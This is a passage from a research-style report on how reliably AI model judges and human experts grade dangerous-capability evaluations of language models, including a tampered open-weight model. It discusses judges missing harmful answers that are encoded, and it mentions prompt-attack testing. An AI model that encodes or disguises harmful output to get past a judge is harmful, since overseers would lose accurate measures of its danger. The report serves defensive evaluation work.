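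For one biology test, PhD scientists wrote troubleshooting questions about laboratory protocols they had used. After quality checks, 52 protocols remained, and 12 other PhD experts answered one question about each to provide a human baseline. These experts did not check a judge's verdicts on the tampered model's answers.

Model judges graded at least two of the other tests. A prompted GPT-4o graded short answers about errors in protocols, and another model graded the long-form questions about biological threats against detailed rubrics. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often either judge agreed with experts. If the judges scored the fine-tuned model's answers too low, the study would have understated the model's ability.

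Some of their tests avoid this problem. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, and a program can check whether a model has found the hidden string that solves a capture-the-flag hacking challenge. The fine-tuned model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on multiple-choice questions about tacit biological knowledge and below it on the hacking challenges. Judge error can't explain either result, but it could have contributed to the model's lower scores on the biology tests that other models graded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability in either field. Such a review can catch a bad inference, but it will reveal a judge's misses only if someone reads the outputs.

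RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with human experts more directly. The judge graded laboratory instructions written by 11 language models. Preliminary results suggested that it applied the rubrics as well as the experts did, but the researchers call for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

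*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing a model judge on four sets of expert-graded answers, including two in biology and one from HarmBench. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, cutting average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline judges. In several cases it matched or beat a small group of non-expert graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. This suggests that money for human readers is better spent on specialists, at least for technical answers. The paper also recommends that benchmark developers check their judges against domain experts before using them.

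There is less published evidence on chemistry. Reed and colleagues reviewed the tests in three 2025 model reports, and the only test listed as covering chemistry was part of a multiple-choice benchmark, which needs no judge.

STREAM's invented sample report describes what a good check might look like. Three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 10% of answers (192 of 1,920), and their grades have an average correlation of about 0.8 with the judge's. A judge could reach that correlation and still miss every harmful answer that is encoded. Suppose 60 of the 192 answers are harmful and in plain English, 10 are harmful and encoded, and the rest are harmless. A judge that misses all 10 encoded answers and gets everything else right would have a correlation of 0.89 with the correct labels. Researchers therefore need to report misses for each form of text as well as overall agreement.

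The check in *AI Security Leaderboard*, described earlier, comes closer to doing this, because people read replies from both of the judge's verdict categories and it reports separate miss rates for biology and hacking. That check used prompt attacks, but researchers could apply the same design to tampered models.

### How reliable are the experts?

Expert labels contain errors too, and even a few can distort an estimate of rare misses. Suppose that none of the 900 judge-negatives is harmful, but an expert wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs as harmful. If the expert reads a sample of 60, there is a 70% chance of at least one such mistake, and each would count as 15 misses when the sample is scaled up to 900. A second expert should therefore recheck every judge-negative that the first marks as harmful, which takes little time because there will be few of them.

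Experts can also overlook harm. If they recognise only 80% of harmful outputs, finding none in 60 gives an upper bound of about 6.1% instead of 4.9%, or 55 possible misses instead of 44. Such mistakes are plausible in technical subjects. On the open-ended protocol test that Wallace and colleagues used, an expert at the 80th percentile answered 54% of questions correctly, and on the original virology test, the average expert scored 22%. Checking an answer with references available should be easier than producing one, but these scores are a reason not to treat one specialist's label as the truth.

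When harmful outputs are rare, experts can have a high rate of agreement by chance. Two readers who each marked a random 2% of outputs as harmful would agree about 96% of the time. It is more informative to report how many outputs both readers marked as harmful and how many only one did. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a simple majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent. The one reader who recognises a dangerous step may be the only one who has worked with that method, so the readers should discuss such cases before voting.

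If experts are equally likely to mislabel outputs from two models, their mistakes mostly make a real difference between the models harder to detect, but if they are stricter with one model, they can create a false difference, as a model judge can. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides a statistical framework for separating random mistakes from consistent ones, and for estimating how individual graders differ and whether they favour certain models. Hiding the model's identity reduces the risk of favouritism, although the model's writing style may still reveal it.

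Expert reading is still useful because experts who receive the decoded version of encoded or disguised text are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the judge. When one expert finds a working procedure in an output that the judge called safe, others can check it step by step. Noise in the labels is a good reason to widen the intervals and use a second reader, but not to assume that the judge is right.

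### Handling dangerous outputs

The outputs that most need expert review may also be the most dangerous to circulate. Researchers can limit access to vetted readers who need the material for their work, and have them read it on machines without an internet connection. These readers don't always need a government security clearance. RAND (2024) reported that its research on AI and biological attacks involved no classified information and required no clearances. Readers would need clearances if they had to use classified knowledge to tell whether an answer would work.

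Researchers should decode encoded outputs on the same isolated machines. Pasting them into an online decoder or a hosted model creates another copy outside the researchers' control, and a hosted model may refuse them. During the RAND tests in *Judge Reliability Harness*, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes raised safety errors when checking altered replies, so those researchers switched to a weaker model. Readers need both the original text and the decoded version, because a faulty decoder could turn a harmful answer into gibberish.

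Rubrics can be hazardous too, because a list of the steps a complete answer must contain is close to the answer itself. Researchers can publish a version that omits the names of pathogens, materials and methods but keeps the number of steps and the scoring rule. STREAM accepts redacted rubrics, judge prompts and sample questions. If details can't be published at all, it recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

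The reports that Reed and colleagues examined, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not go this far. None included even a redacted sample question from its chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer that never compared its judge's grades with anyone else's can still get full credit on that point by briefly explaining why.

Outsiders can check a good deal without seeing any dangerous text. For each group, researchers can publish how many outputs the judge flagged and how many it passed, how many of each the experts read, and how many of those they found harmful. Anyone could then recalculate the error rates and intervals. Researchers can also release the judge's exact version, its settings and, where safe, its prompt, so that others can run it on similar but harmless material.

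Ordinary laboratory protocols could serve as that material. Outsiders could remove a vital step from a protocol or rewrite it in a cipher, then check whether the judge rates its completeness correctly. This would not show how the judge responds to a dangerous subject, so someone with access to the real outputs would still have to check that.
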